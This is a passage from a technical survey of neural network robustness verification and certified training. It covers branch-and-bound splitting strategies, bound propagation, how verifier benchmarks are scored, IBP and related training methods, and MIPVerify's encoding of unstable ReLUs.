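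A well-chosen search would need fewer than $2^{784}$ subproblems, because a verifier does not have to halve every pixel's range. But each split achieves little. If all inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron's range, halving one of five inputs narrows that range by 10%, while halving one of 784 narrows it by 0.064%. Cutting the neuron's range in half would then take 784 splits along every branch of the search. Real weights are uneven, so splitting the most influential pixels narrows the range more than this, but few neurons depend mainly on a handful of pixels. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still describes input splitting as intractable for image classification.

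Whether input splitting is practical depends on how many inputs can change independently, which can be far fewer than the number of pixels. A brightness query adds the same amount to every pixel, so only one number varies and a single split halves every pixel's range. Neurify used this on DAVE, a steering network with 30,000 inputs. It proved that brightness changes of up to 10 were safe for all ten test images, but found counterexamples for all ten in the L-infinity ball of radius 10. Much of that difference is due to the network itself, because the ball contains the brightness changes along with vastly more damaging ones. Still, the brightness queries show that high-resolution input alone does not rule out input splitting.

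### Splitting on a neuron's phase

Splitting on a ReLU divides the box where that neuron's input is zero. For a first-layer neuron, this is a slanted cut that can involve every pixel. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out that one such split can divide several input dimensions at once. The neuron with a range of −0.5 to 3.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0 on one side of the cut and from 0 to 3.5 on the other. It is stable on both sides, so one split removes its relaxation error. The number of unstable neurons then limits the depth of the search, however many pixels the image has.

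The Neurify paper compares input splitting with ReLU splitting, using the same relaxation for both. Adding Neurify's tighter relaxation to ReluVal, which splits inputs, settled 15% more cases on average on three fully connected MNIST networks, with 100 images and a limit of ten minutes each. Neurify itself, which splits ReLUs, settled up to 65% more cases than ReluVal. The improved ReluVal still usually timed out at large radii, so better bounds could not make up for splitting inputs instead of ReLUs.

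Splitting on ReLUs also lets Neurify decide more images than its relaxation can alone. On the convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided at a radius of 5, and splitting reduced that to 12. At a radius of 10, splitting only reduced the number from 100 to 90. More neurons become unstable as the ball grows, and the search eventually becomes too large for ReLU splitting as well.

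Input splitting has advantages when it is computationally feasible. Bunel and colleagues note that it only changes the input bounds, so it cannot create contradictory cases, whereas fixing the phases of several ReLUs can. It also makes the bounds in every layer easy to tighten, while a ReLU split may not improve the bounds in earlier layers. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones that have no phases to split on.

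Choosing the best input to split takes more computation as the number of inputs grows, though. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB considers halving each input's range in turn and computes a quick bound for each half, which takes 10 bounds per decision for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for MNIST. They also point out that a verifier could split on any unstable neuron, so the inputs are only a small part of the possible splits in a large network.

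Even on ACAS Xu, splitting inputs was not clearly better than splitting ReLUs. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compared two otherwise similar branch-and-bound methods and found that the choice between them contributed little. Most of the improvement over earlier tools came from recomputing the bounds after each split and choosing splits carefully. Wu and colleagues also found that the two ways of splitting performed nearly equally well on ACAS Xu. Both are workable with five inputs, but only ReLU splitting is workable with 784 independent inputs. Some tools now choose according to the network. For example, OVAL, a verifier described by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, splits on ReLUs when a network has many inputs and can switch to input splitting when it has few.

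### Bounds without a solver

Bound propagation methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepPoly produce a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball:

$$f_t(x) - f_j(x) \ge a \cdot x + c \quad \text{for every } x \in C.$$

The last step is to find the smallest value of this function. The calculation is the same as for a first-layer neuron, and it has a closed form:

$$\min_{x \in C} (a \cdot x + c) = a \cdot x_0 - \varepsilon \|a\|_1 + c.$$

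For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 0.5, with $a = (2, -3)$, $c = 1.2$ and ε = 0.1. The function equals 0.7 at the original image, and $\varepsilon\|a\|_1$ is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.2, reached when the first pixel is 0.4 and the second is 0.6. Since 0.2 is above zero, no image in the box is classified as $j$. The arithmetic is the same for an MNIST image, with 784 terms instead of two, and it doesn't need an optimization solver.

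Ferrari and colleagues derive this minimum from Hölder's inequality, which also covers balls defined by other norms. For a Euclidean ball, the Euclidean norm of $a$ replaces the L1 norm. They use the same procedure to bound the inputs of neurons inside the network, so the whole calculation can run as a series of matrix operations. They also run the network on the minimizing corner. If the margin there is negative, the corner is a counterexample and the search can stop.

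The formula works equally well for an ACAS Xu box, with a separate half-width for each input. But one such calculation is enough more often when the input region is a small ball around an image. ReluVal spent 2.6 hours splitting property 7, so its first set of bounds clearly did not prove the property. On an image with few unstable neurons, one pass for each of the nine other classes may settle the whole query.

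Splitting on a ReLU complicates the last step. Requiring a neuron's input to be positive cuts off part of the ball, and what remains is usually not a box. If the verifier ignores the cut, the closed form still gives a valid bound, but a looser one than the split allows. Neurify therefore passes the split cases to a linear programming solver. Ferrari and colleagues instead add each condition to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative weight that penalizes inputs on the wrong side of the cut. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, and the minimum is again over the full ball, so the closed form still applies. They then use gradient ascent to find weights that make the bound as high as possible.

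Input splitting never has this problem, because dividing a box along an input dimension produces two smaller boxes. *A Unified View* uses this to compute the fast bounds that BaBSB needs to choose its splits. The bounding method that takes the least computation therefore fits most easily with input splitting, which image queries rule out.

### From verdicts to percentages

In the early ACAS Xu experiments, the goal was to prove each property or find a counterexample. An "unknown" result left a safety requirement unresolved. *A Unified View* reported the percentage of its 188 ACAS Xu queries that each tool settled, counting proofs and valid counterexamples equally. BaBSB settled 98.40% (185 queries) within an hour, and Reluplex settled 79.26% (149 queries) within two hours.

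Research on image classifiers usually reported certified accuracy, which each "unknown" lowers by only one image. An incomplete verifier that proves 80 of 100 images robust has a respectable result, and readers can rank it above one that proves 75. This measure made it easy to compare tools that do no splitting, which might have had nothing to report on a query like property 7.

The percentage also suits research on defenses because test images are a sample, so the certified share estimates how much protection the network offers on other images from the same source. With 100 images and a true share near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a lead of two or three points between networks tested on different samples means little. The ACAS Xu properties, however, are separate requirements, so proving nine of them does not make up for failing the tenth.

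A score that counts only proofs leaves out the counterexamples a verifier finds. On its smallest MNIST network, with 48 ReLUs, Neurify proved 267 of 500 queries and found counterexamples for the other 233. It settled every query but would score 53%. On the convolutional MNIST network, it proved 91 of 800 queries, found 476 counterexamples and timed out on 233. It settled 71% of the queries but would score 11%. A verifier that proved the same 91 and answered "unknown" to the rest would also score 11%, although it would leave 709 queries open instead of 233.

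Counterexamples are also easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the input. Shriver and colleagues built this check into DNNV. It has been needed in practice, since Wang and colleagues report that rounding errors led Reluplex to give false counterexamples to property 2 on two ACAS Xu networks. The 35 failures that Katz and colleagues had reported for that property are therefore probably a slight overcount.

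Scoring verifiers by the certified share, which gives no credit for finding counterexamples, is reasonable if attacks such as PGD already find them quickly and reliably. On ACAS Xu, a leading gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner missed many of them. Wang and colleagues ran it from random starting points on 40 queries known to have counterexamples. It succeeded on 24 of the queries with 50 starting points and on only 6 with 10. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. Attacks on images may miss fewer, since a small ball is probably easier to search locally than a wide ACAS Xu box, but this comparison does not test that.

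According to Bak and colleagues, the 2021 verification competition compromised by giving a tool 10 points for a proof, 10 for a counterexample that random tests and a simple attack had missed, and only 1 for an easy counterexample. A tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer. The choice of images could still leave few counterexamples to find. For the competition's residual networks on CIFAR-10, the team that proposed the benchmark kept only images on which a 100-step PGD attack with five restarts had failed.

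## Training that makes networks easier to verify

Leaving out images on which PGD succeeds raises the share of benchmark queries that a verifier can prove, but training can raise it more because it changes the network. An undefended network often has counterexamples close to most images, so a verifier can prove little about it. Adversarial training removes many of those counterexamples. Certified training also adjusts the weights so that a particular relaxation gives tight bounds.

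### Adversarial training

Most robust training methods start from the same objective. Instead of the loss at each training image, they try to minimize the worst loss in the ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta), y_i\big).$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights, $y_i$ is the true class of image $x_i$, and $L$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the true class scores well above the others. Finding the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as verification, so each method replaces it with something easier to compute.

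*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, approximates the worst-case loss with an attack. For each training image, PGD searches the ball around it for an input with a high loss, and the optimizer then takes a gradient step on the weights using that input instead of the original image. Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable and PGD can miss the worst input, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

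Adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that this bound is loosest where the attack fails to find an existing counterexample, so minimizing it can produce a network that defeats the attack without being robust.

This loss contains no relaxation, but it still makes verification somewhat easier. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, explain why using a linear network. The worst perturbation changes the network's output by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so adversarial training acts like an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero. They also saw many sparse layers in adversarially trained deep networks. Smaller weights should leave fewer neurons unstable too, because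 they narrow each neuron's range.

The effect is too weak to make complete verification practical. Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network with about 4,800 ReLUs against PGD at ε = 0.1, and on average 1,518 of the ReLUs were unstable. PGD could not fool the network on 95.04% of test images, but the complete verifier MIPVerify, given an hour per image, proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust.

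### The linear-programming dual

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) puts the verifier's bound into the training loss. Wong and Kolter start from the triangle relaxation, which turns a robustness query into a linear program. Solving one such program for every training image and wrong class would take far too long, so they use each program's dual, a second optimization problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound on the first. They pick one feasible dual solution by a fixed rule instead of running a solver.

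The calculation resembles backpropagation, the backward pass that ordinary training uses to compute gradients. It starts from the margin over one wrong class and moves back through the layers. At a neuron that is always active it passes the signal on unchanged, and at one that is always inactive it passes on zero. At an unstable neuron it multiplies the signal by $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The result is a lower bound $J$ on the margin, which can be written as

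$$J = a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_1 - \sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} s_j \,\frac{-u_j l_j}{u_j - l_j}.$$

The first three terms are the minimum of a linear function over the ball, the same closed form that Fast-Lin and DeepPoly use. The sum is the penalty from the relaxation. Only unstable neurons contribute to it, each adding the height of its triangle at zero multiplied by $s_j \ge 0$, which measures how strongly an increase in that neuron's output would lower the margin. The same procedure, applied layer by layer, gives the bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$.

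For cross-entropy, the training loss for an image of class $t$ is then

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{-J_j}\Big),$$

where $J_j$ is the bound on the margin over class $j$. Wong and Kolter prove that this is at least the worst-case loss. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, including the bounds on the hidden neurons, so ordinary gradient descent can minimize it.

Gradient descent can lower this loss by increasing the true margin, by making the output less sensitive to the pixels, or by shrinking the triangles. The triangle term has a larger gradient for the bound closer to zero. For example, a neuron with a range of −0.5 to 3.5 has a triangle of height 0.4375. Raising the lower bound by 0.1 reduces the height to 0.359, while lowering the upper bound by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.436. When the lower bound reaches zero, the neuron is stable and its penalty disappears. Minimizing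 the loss therefore directly encourages neurons to become stable, at least those that affect the margin.

Wong and Kolter compared ordinary and certified training on four datasets. The table gives the errors for each method. The bound is the share of test examples that their relaxation could not certify.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary error | PGD error | Bound on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
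| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% → 1.80% | 81.68% → 4.11% | 100% → 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 9.36% → 21.73% | 81.85% → 31.63% | 100% → 34.53% |
| HAR (human activity) | 0.05 | 4.95% → 7.80% | 63.82% → 21.52% | 81.56% → 21.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 16.01% → 20.38% | 83.43% → 33.74% | 100% → 40.67% |

PGD already broke more than 80% of the examples on the networks with bounds of 100%, so the looseness of the relaxation is not the main reason for those bounds. For the certified networks on MNIST, PGD and the relaxation disagreed about fewer than 2% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could hardly improve on this relaxation there. Certified training raised the ordinary error on all four datasets and more than doubled it on Fashion-MNIST.

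Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Their method needs one pass through the network for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron, so having fewer unstable neurons also speeds up training.

A follow-up paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), extended the approach to larger networks and to CIFAR-10. In its best single-network results, as listed by Xiao and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 classified 68.28% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 53.89%. At 8/255, these figures fell to 28.67% and 21.78%. A network that misclassifies more than 70% of unperturbed images has little practical use, but it can still serve as a benchmark on which a relaxation proves most of what is provable.

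### Adding only ReLU stability

Wong and Kolter's training improves robustness and reduces relaxation error at the same time, so its results cannot separate the two effects. Xiao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of stability by keeping adversarial training and adding a loss term that depends only on whether neurons are stable.

The product of the signs of a neuron's bounds $l$ and $u$ shows whether the neuron is stable, but it is constant except where it jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, which they call RS Loss:

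$$F(u, l) = -\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

For a range of −0.5 to 3.5, the product $u \cdot l$ is −1.75 and $F$ is about 0.64. For a stable range of 0.5 to 2.5, $F$ is about −0.98. The training objective is the adversarial loss plus a small weight times the sum of $F$ over all ReLUs. $F$ is steepest near $u \cdot l = -1$ and almost flat when both bounds are far from zero, so a neuron with a range of −4 to 4 gets almost no push toward stability until something else narrows its range.

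During training, the bounds come from interval arithmetic. An improved version cancels terms that two always-active neurons share, and the group used it where memory allowed. Both versions overestimate the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty applies to every unstable neuron and some stable ones. On the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, the improved version overcounted by at most 0.4% in the first two layers and by up to 36.8% in the third, where plain interval arithmetic overcounted by up to 128.5%.

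Before adding RS Loss, the group built a strong control. The table shows the steps on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with MIPVerify as the verifier. Small-weight pruning sets near-zero weights to exactly zero. ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU with a linear function if it is either active or inactive on fewer than 10% of training images.

| Training, each row adding a step | Unstable ReLUs | Average solve time | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
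|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 19.00% |
| L1 penalty | 505.3 | 21.99 s | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| Small-weight pruning | 502.7 | 11.71 s | 98.99% | 89.13% |
| ReLU pruning (control) | 278.2 | 6.43 s | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| RS Loss | 101.0 | 0.49 s | 98.68% | 94.33% |

MIPVerify had a time limit of one hour per image for the plain adversarially trained network and two minutes for the others. Even with the shorter limit, a penalty on the size of the weights raised certified accuracy from 19% to 82%, and this was most of the improvement, before RS Loss was added. PGD accuracy stayed near 95% throughout, so the verifier settled many more images although the networks were about equally resistant to attack.

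Xiao and colleagues then measured what RS Loss adds over the control baseline at three MNIST radii and two CIFAR-10 radii. Each cell gives the value without RS Loss, followed by the value with it.

| Dataset and ε | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
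| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40% → 98.10% | 93.14% → 93.14% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

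On MNIST, the stability term made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The solving times exclude the step in which MIPVerify computes bounds and builds the optimization problem. At ε = 0.1, where solving was 13 times faster, that step took 9.61 seconds for the control and 4.98 seconds for the network with RS Loss. The total time per image fell from about 16 to 5.5 seconds, roughly a threefold speedup.

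On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RS Loss almost tripled certified accuracy, but ordinary accuracy dropped by ten points and PGD accuracy by more than four. The verifier's proofs and counterexamples put adversarial accuracy between 20.27% and 22.74% for the regularized network, and between 7.09% and 31.28% for the control. The control may well be more robust, but a benchmark that reports only certified accuracy would rank it far behind.

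A larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3 had the same problem. When trained with RS Loss, its PGD accuracy was 93.25%, slightly higher than the smaller network's 92.05%, but its certified accuracy was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. The verifier ran out of time on nearly a quarter of the images.

Training more strongly for ReLU stability eventually lowers accuracy, even on MNIST. With about four times the usual weight on RS Loss, a network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the term. Verification was 65 times faster, and ordinary accuracy was one percentage point lower. Xiao and colleagues suspect that MNIST networks have more capacity than they need, so the training can simplify them with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. This is plausible because a network with no unstable neurons in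 a ball around an input is linear there.

The verifier that benefited in this experiment, MIPVerify, is complete, which matters for the claim that MNIST and CIFAR benchmarks favored relaxations. With fewer unstable neurons, MIPVerify has fewer cases to search. Xiao and colleagues expect these networks to help relaxation-based methods too, since unstable neurons cause most of the relaxation error, but they don't report testing this. They also note that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, so the experiment is not a perfect test of stability alone.

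### Semidefinite training and certificates that do not transfer

Training can also make a bound tight without making neurons stable. Raghunathan and colleagues developed such a method for networks with one hidden layer at about the same time as Wong and Kolter. They bound how far a wrong class can gain on the true one by following the gradient of the margin $f$ across the ball:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\tilde{x} \in C} \|\nabla f(\tilde{x})\|_1.$$

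In this formula $f$ is the wrong class's score minus the true class's, so a negative value means a correct classification. The gradient depends on the weights and on the slope of each ReLU, which is 0 or 1. The bound lets every slope take any value between 0 and 1, even if no image in the ball produces it. The remaining problem resembles MAXCUT, a hard problem in graph theory, and Raghunathan and colleagues relax it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

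Solving that program at each training step would again be too slow, so they also use the dual. Their training objective is

$$\sum_n L(x_n, y_n) + \sum_{i \ne j} \lambda^{ij}\Big[D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\big) + \mathbf{1}^\top \max(c^{ij}, 0)\Big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the matrix $M^{ij}$ contains products of the network's weights, and $\lambda_{\max}^+$ is its largest eigenvalue after the subtraction, or zero if all are negative. $D$ is the number of inputs plus hidden neurons plus one. The optimizer adjusts the numbers in $c^{ij}$ along with the weights. Any choice of these numbers gives a valid bound, so training also produces a certificate. The constants $\lambda^{ij}$ set how much the bound matters relative to ordinary accuracy.

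The bracketed term does not depend on any image or neuron's bounds. Minimizing it makes the network less sensitive over the entire input space but does not specifically keep a neuron in one phase within a small ball. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the resulting network had an ordinary error of 4.2%, a PGD error of 15% and a certified error bound of 35%.

Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same shape, trained with their linear-programming method. Their linear-programming bound certified that no attack could raise this network's error above 26%, but the semidefinite bound on its error was 93%. Conversely, the linear-programming bound was 99% for the network trained with the semidefinite method. Both networks classified more than three quarters of the images correctly under PGD attack, so the 93% and 99% figures were high because the bounds were loose.

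A later paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), introduced a different semidefinite relaxation that works for any number of layers. It describes a ReLU by $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and $y(y - x) = 0$, and replaces the products of variables with entries of a matrix. Because the matrix links the neurons, the relaxation can exclude some combinations of outputs that are allowed when each ReLU is relaxed separately to a triangle. Raghunathan et al. tested it on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, using three networks that had not been trained for this relaxation. The table gives the percentage of images that each method left uncertified, with the PGD error as a lower bound.

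| Method | Network from semidefinite training | Network from linear-programming training | Network from PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD error (lower limit) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear-programming relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Older semidefinite bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

On the network from linear-programming training, the two general relaxations gave nearly equal results, 20% and 22%, but on the other networks they were 77 and 82 percentage points apart. A benchmark consisting only of the first network would therefore show almost none of the difference in tightness. It would also make the looser relaxation look like the better choice, because that relaxation took about 5 minutes per image and the new semidefinite relaxation took about 25.

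Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to neuron stability. Each network had 500 hidden neurons. On a typical image, 20% of them (about 100) could switch phase in the network trained with linear programming, compared with 75% (about 375) in the one trained with semidefinite programming. The comparison on the PGD-trained network is harder to interpret because that network has three hidden layers and both relaxations used plain interval arithmetic to bound its hidden neurons. Linear programming with tighter intermediate bounds would probably have certified some images rather than none.

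### Training with intervals

Intervals are much looser than either of these relaxations, but they require so little computation that they are practical for training large networks. DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev published in 2018, used interval arithmetic, also called Box, and a more precise variant called hBox. The same year, Gowal and colleagues presented the purely interval-based approach under the name interval bound propagation, or IBP.

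As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out for the first layer, a linear layer turns one box into another. If the incoming box has center $\mu$ and half-width $r$, the outgoing one has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero. After the last layer, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. The IBP loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, computed with the lowest score for the true class and the highest score for every other class.

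Suppose the true class scores between 2 and 5, one wrong class between −1 and 1.5, and the other between 0 and 3. At the midpoints of these intervals, the true class leads clearly and the cross-entropy loss is 0.16. In the worst case the intervals allow, the true class scores 2 and the wrong classes score 1.5 and 3, so a wrong class wins and the loss is 1.46. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, even if no single image can produce all three scores.

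Because the half-widths grow with the absolute values of the weights, IBP training favors small weights and neurons whose outputs vary little. Always-inactive neurons are especially useful because their outputs have zero width and add nothing to the next layer's ranges. The interval loss lacks the triangle penalty in Wong and Kolter's loss, so it does not separately reward making active neurons stable, and stability instead results from the shrinking ranges.

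hBox computes bounds as ReluVal does, with linear formulas for stable neurons and plain intervals for unstable ones. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals for all hidden layers and a tighter method, CROWN, for the output. CROWN uses the same ReLU relaxation as DeepPoly. During training, the weight on this mixed bound falls from 1 to 0, so that the loss ends up as plain IBP. The tighter bound thus guides the early steps, and the final network suits intervals.

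COLT, by Balunović and Vechev (2020), combines an attack with a relaxation. It encloses the possible outputs of a hidden layer in a convex shape, runs a PGD search inside that shape, and trains the later layers on the points it finds, then moves on to the next layer. The shape also includes outputs that no allowed image can produce, so this is stricter than ordinary adversarial training. But the search does not always find the worst point, so the training loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

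### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with a tighter relaxation usually gives lower certified accuracy, even though a tighter relaxation proves more about a fixed network. They first measured each relaxation's tightness on an MNIST network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. Then they trained the same architecture with each relaxation and used that same relaxation to certify the resulting network at ε = 0.3.

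| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (as in DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ uses the same ReLU relaxation as Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method. Across four datasets and several architectures, training with a tighter relaxation never consistently beat training with intervals. A tighter relaxation did better only for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP without the switch reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% and the best of the tighter methods reached 24.3%. CROWN needed too much memory to train that network.

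Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best possible weights for it give at least as high a certified accuracy. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, but its certified accuracy was 3.1 points lower. Gradient descent must therefore be finding worse weights for hBox, and the researchers propose two reasons.

CROWN's lower bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, CROWN uses $y \ge 0$ if the range of $z$ extends further below zero and $y \ge z$ if it extends further above. An example is a network that computes $\max(x + w, 0) + 1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. When $w$ is just below zero, CROWN uses $y \ge 0$ and guarantees an output of at least 1. When $w$ is just above zero, it uses $y \ge z$ and the guarantee drops to almost 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient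 just before the jump does not reflect it. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ never jump in this way.

The other reason, which they call sensitivity, is how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. They shift the first-layer weights by a step δ along the gradient and express the bound as a function of δ. For IBP the function is linear as long as no sign changes. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by the slope $u/(u-l)$ at unstable neurons, and $u$ and $l$ themselves depend on δ, so each further layer makes the expression more complicated. The result is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree can reach

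$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer and $B$ grows with depth. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, $B$ is 1 and the limit is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. The limit is a worst case, though, and does not show how irregular the loss is in practice.

The evidence for the effect of jumps is stronger. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount and compared this continuous version with versions that also contained artificial jumps. The versions with jumps were all strictly tighter than the continuous one and about as tight as each other. At one setting, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, presumably because its intervals were tighter. With more frequent jumps, accuracy fell to 68.0%, then to 24.9%, and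 finally to 11.3%, about the accuracy of guessing. The versions with jumps differed substantially only in how frequent the jumps were, so jumps alone can ruin training.

The evidence for the role of sensitivity comes mainly from comparing existing relaxations, which differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. Other researchers had suggested that tight relaxations regularize the network too much or make optimization difficult. Jovanović and colleagues' account makes the optimization argument more specific.

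The paradox affects how well a benchmark can distinguish verifiers. If the best certified network in a paper comes from interval training, even the loosest relaxation can prove much of its robustness, which leaves less for a more precise verifier to prove. The verifiers' results would differ more on an undefended network of the same size and accuracy, provided the radius is small enough for the network to be robust at all.

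### Certified training in 2026

Researchers still use nearly the same tests. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, radii already common in 2018. It adds TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, at 1/255. The usual network now has seven layers. The paper verifies its networks with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

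On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under known attacks is much higher than the certified results of the early methods, but it comes without a proof of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that are certifiable by design, puts the best accuracy under attack at 74%, achieved by a network whose training included 300 million generated images. If the scaling trend holds, approaching a plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as that network used.

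At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, the best certified results now come from Lipschitz-based methods, not the methods described above. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* calls them the unquestioned state of the art at that radius. The architecture of these networks limits how much their output can change when the input changes. If the margin at the original image is large enough, robustness follows directly from that limit, which removes much of the computation a ReLU verifier would otherwise have to do.

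More data helps these networks too. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Another group measured a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many new images as the last.

For ReLU networks at 2/255, recent progress has come partly from distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The two distillation papers from 2026 use teachers that are robust against attacks but were not trained primarily for tight bounds. Imitating them should leave the new network less heavily restricted than pure interval training would. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports gains in line with the best recent advances, but its method requires noticeably more computation during training or verification.

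The extra verification time and the switch from plain relaxations to α,β-CROWN would both be consistent with networks that have more unstable neurons and leave more work to branch and bound. But both are indirect signs, and verification can also take longer because more images are robust and need a proof. Counts of unstable neurons like those of Xiao and colleagues would be better evidence that newer methods regularize less.

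## The MIPVerify experiments

Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in networks trained by several of these methods and measured how long their verifier, MIPVerify, took on each. Although MIPVerify is complete, its success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not count much against the claim that these datasets favored convex relaxations. It gets much of its speed from the bounds it computes before searching, and it was very fast on a network whose training had already made such bounds tight.

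### Encoding an unstable ReLU

For each unstable ReLU, with input $x$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, MIPVerify adds one variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le x$, and since $y \ge x$, we get $y = x$. If $a = 0$, the third becomes $y \le 0$, so the output is 0, and $y \ge x$ means the input must be negative or zero. The constraints therefore allow only the two phases of the ReLU. A stable neuron needs no extra variable, because MIPVerify can write it as $y = x$ or $y = 0$.

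The solver then either finds a counterexample in the ball or proves there is none. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver that works by branch and bound. It first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and splits on individual variables only if that program does not settle the query.

This first linear program is the triangle relaxation. Eliminating $a$ from the two upper limits gives the upper edge of Ehlers's triangle. Tjeng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter's verifier is based on the same linear program, so MIPVerify, which searches only where the relaxation fails, will quickly find any proof that verifier can find.

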